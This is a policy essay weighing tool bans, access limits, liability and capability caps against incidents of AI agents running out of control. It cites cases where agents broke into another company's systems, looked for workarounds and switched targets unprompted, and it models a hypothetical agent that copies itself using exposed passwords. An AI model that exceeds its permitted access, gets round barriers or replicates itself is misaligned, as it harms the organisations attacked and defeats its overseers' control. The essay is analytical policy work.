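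Tool bans are usually weak because people can switch to substitutes, but a ban can work when the substitutes don't carry the same danger. In October 2026 a Homeland Security order barred American civilian agencies from buying or using products from the Chinese company DeepSeek because sensitive data could reach Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*. An agency that switches to a supplier with no ties to Beijing avoids that risk. The same reasoning would justify banning an agent tool with a serious flaw that its rivals don't share.

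The burden of a ban also depends on how easily users can replace the tool, which critics of tool bans tend to overlook. If an operator can replace a banned tool in an afternoon, the ban achieves little but also places little burden on honest users. Both the benefit and the burden grow when a product is hard to replace. The June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models was an extreme case because, as Goertzel points out in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, it covered even the company's own foreign employees.

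Restrictions can also burden defenders. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could not use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to analyze the attack, because both developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. It used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Schneier attributes the limits to developers' fear that the government will ban models they don't restrict. Such a ban risks weakening defenders along with attackers, like an airline security rule that weakens passengers along with hijackers. A developer can reduce the problem by giving verified defenders access to the restricted abilities, though it would have to include companies like Hugging Face before they are attacked.

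The best argument for a tool ban is that it gives people time to respond. Schneier concedes that the delay from a model ban might be useful if people used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution able to bring about that agreement. More modest goals seem realistic. In August 2006, a sweeping ban on liquids gave officials six and a half weeks to work out a narrower rule, and a delay of a few weeks would also let software companies fix a known flaw.

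A temporary ban still needs a way to end. Brodsky (2026) writes in *Why Airport Rules (Almost) Never Change* that airport rules are "nearly impossible to walk back", though she notes exceptions. AI already has an exception too. The June order on Anthropic's models ended after a cyber review, as Ticong (2026) reported in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. Like the laptop ban, that order hurt a company with a strong reason to get it lifted. A free tool may have no owner with the money or influence to get a ban lifted.

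### Where agents differ from terrorists

One reason to expect less displacement than in aviation is that the agents in the known incidents were trying to finish assigned tasks and had no campaign to continue. Blocking a tool might have made many of them fail, whereas terrorists can study a published rule and plan around it for months.

But an agent can also find a substitute without any long-term plan. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* say that agents tend to look for workarounds when they meet an obstacle. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by the security group Unit 42, in which a model failed against one target and started looking for a better one without a person telling it to. The session shows that an agent can switch targets within a single task, but not how common this is.

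Persistence also weakens some barriers more than others. Many ordinary defenses assume that an attacker will get tired or move on, as AI Central notes, and software doesn't get tired. If a barrier stops 99 percent of independent tries, an agent that makes 100 tries has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A barrier that only makes entry unlikely is therefore much weaker against agents than against people. Removing the connection altogether avoids this weakness, because repeated attempts don't make entry any more likely.

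Regulators of AI agents also have an advantage over airport security officials, who cannot change what terrorists want, because a developer can retrain its model or stop running it. Four developers account for most of the known incidents, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, so changes at one company could affect a large share of cases. TechRadar's article from Optiv says that the Anthropic and Meta incidents involved the same outside testing company. Better checks at that contractor might have done more than a ban on any tool.

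Retraining is not a dependable fix, though. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such an incident. Monitoring is an easier place to start. According to a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring systems weren't active during the Hugging Face incident, and that they could have flagged the behavior more than a day before the breach if they had been.

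Computing power might be easier to control than software, because an agent framework is easy to copy but hundreds of capable agents need a lot of hardware. A cloud company can cut off a customer whose agents are attacking others. This argument is strongest for agents that depend on a large developer or cloud company. Schneier points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals American models and is free to download, so neither a developer nor a government can make every user keep the model's safeguards.

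### The argument over what to regulate

Gleb Tsipursky argues in Common Dreams for regulating an agent's authority instead of its intelligence. Under his proposal, software that summarizes a memo would face light rules, while an agent that can run code, spend money or change important systems would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval and a reliable way to shut it down. He argues that anyone can observe whether a model can reach a protected database, whereas developers could spend years disputing whether it is "superintelligent".

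Tsipursky helps organizations adopt AI for a living, so he has an interest in rules that permit most uses. His idea is still sound, but an agent's authority is harder to observe than he suggests. OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to be able to reach Hugging Face. An inspector reading their permissions would have thought they were safe, so someone also has to test what an agent can reach when it tries. Tsipursky wants such tests, along with mandatory incident reports modeled partly on aviation, where investigators study what failed.

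The headline of Capelouto (2026), *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI*, is about companies, but its metaphor would fit a series of tool bans even better. Cybersecurity leaders made the point about models in an open letter described in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. They called the June order misguided because existing models with refined harnesses could already do similar work. The Council on Foreign Relations draws a different lesson from the order, arguing that without a comprehensive federal law the government can only improvise with powers such as export controls. On that view, better legislation would make bans less arbitrary.

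Some lawmakers and officials want to avoid the problem of substitutes by limiting how capable models can be. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose this in their bill, and Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright. A capability limit is the most general measure, since a weaker model would be less dangerous with any tool. It would also rule out more uses than any other measure, and it would need wide international support to cover models developed elsewhere.

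Schneier goes to the other extreme and calls all attempts at control "futile", including kill switches, export controls and pauses in research. He argues that most of these measures apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own computers. His argument is persuasive about criminals who can download an open model, but much less so about accidents at a large developer, because a kill switch at OpenAI can stop OpenAI's agents even if nobody else has one. His list also leaves out limits on what agents can access, though these fit his conclusion that policy should concentrate on defense.

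President Trump has argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*. That is a serious objection to pausing development but a weaker one to limiting access, which mostly affects how companies run agents. China has also restricted agents, and its notices reportedly extended the OpenClaw ban to relatives of military personnel, according to The Indian Express.

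Liability would leave companies to decide which protections work. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues for strict liability, security certificates for agents, and insurers that refuse to cover badly controlled ones. His company sells security products and would probably benefit. But liability has an advantage over any list of banned tools, because a developer that pays for damage has a reason to prevent it whatever method its agents use. However, an outbreak could do more damage than a company could pay for.

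### One outbreak under a ban and under access limits

Suppose an agent running on a popular free framework gets stuck on a task and uses passwords people left exposed to start copies of itself on other organizations' computers. Each copy starts two more the next day and none after that. If there is one copy on day zero, there are 1,024 new copies on day ten, when officials identify the framework and ban it.

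The ban's early effect depends on whether officials can shut down the source of the framework that copies need to run. The ban does nothing to copies that already have the framework. If new copies can get it from older ones, the outbreak continues and reaches 131,072 new copies a day one week later. Closing a single public site stops the growth if every new copy has to download the framework from there.

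The ban might also prevent later outbreaks. Let *u* be the share of agents that use the framework, *b* the share of their operators who obey the ban, *s* the share of those operators who switch to another framework, and *k* the risk of the substitute compared with the banned one. The ban then cuts the number of new outbreaks by

*u* × *b* × (1 − *s* × *k*).

Access limits work on the spread instead. If they protect a share *c* of the computers and stop a share *e* of the attempts to enter those, each copy starts, on average,

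2 × (1 − *c* × *e*)

new copies. When this number is below one, the outbreak dies out.

In the table, 60 percent of agents use the framework, 90 percent of their operators obey the ban, and 90 percent of those who obey switch. The access limits protect 60 percent of computers from the start.

| Measure | Assumption that decides the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ban | Other frameworks are just as risky | 5% fewer later outbreaks |
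| Tool ban | Other frameworks are half as risky | 30% fewer |
| Tool ban | Other frameworks are a tenth as risky | 49% fewer |
| Access limits | Stop 80% of attempts | 1 or 2 new copies on day ten |
| Access limits | Stop 40% of attempts | 66 new copies on day ten |
| Access limits | Fail everywhere because of one shared flaw | 1,024 new copies on day ten |

The tool ban would help a lot if the framework caused the outbreak, but hardly at all if the cause was the model or the exposed passwords. Access limits can almost stop the spread even if no one knows which framework the agents use, but they have to work well and can't all depend on the same product. Even in the best case in the table, each copy still starts 1.04 others, so the outbreak would grow very slowly. Protecting 70 percent of the computers would lower that number to 0.88, and the outbreak would end after about eight copies on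 average.

The example favors access limits by assuming they were in place before the outbreak. Officials can announce a ban in a day, while airlines had about 19 months after the attacks to fit stronger cockpit doors. That speed matters if the ban does slow the agents, because an outbreak that doubles daily grows 128-fold in a week. Stopping the growth for seven days would give organizations time to change the exposed passwords while there were still thousands of copies instead of hundreds of thousands. The ban could then end.
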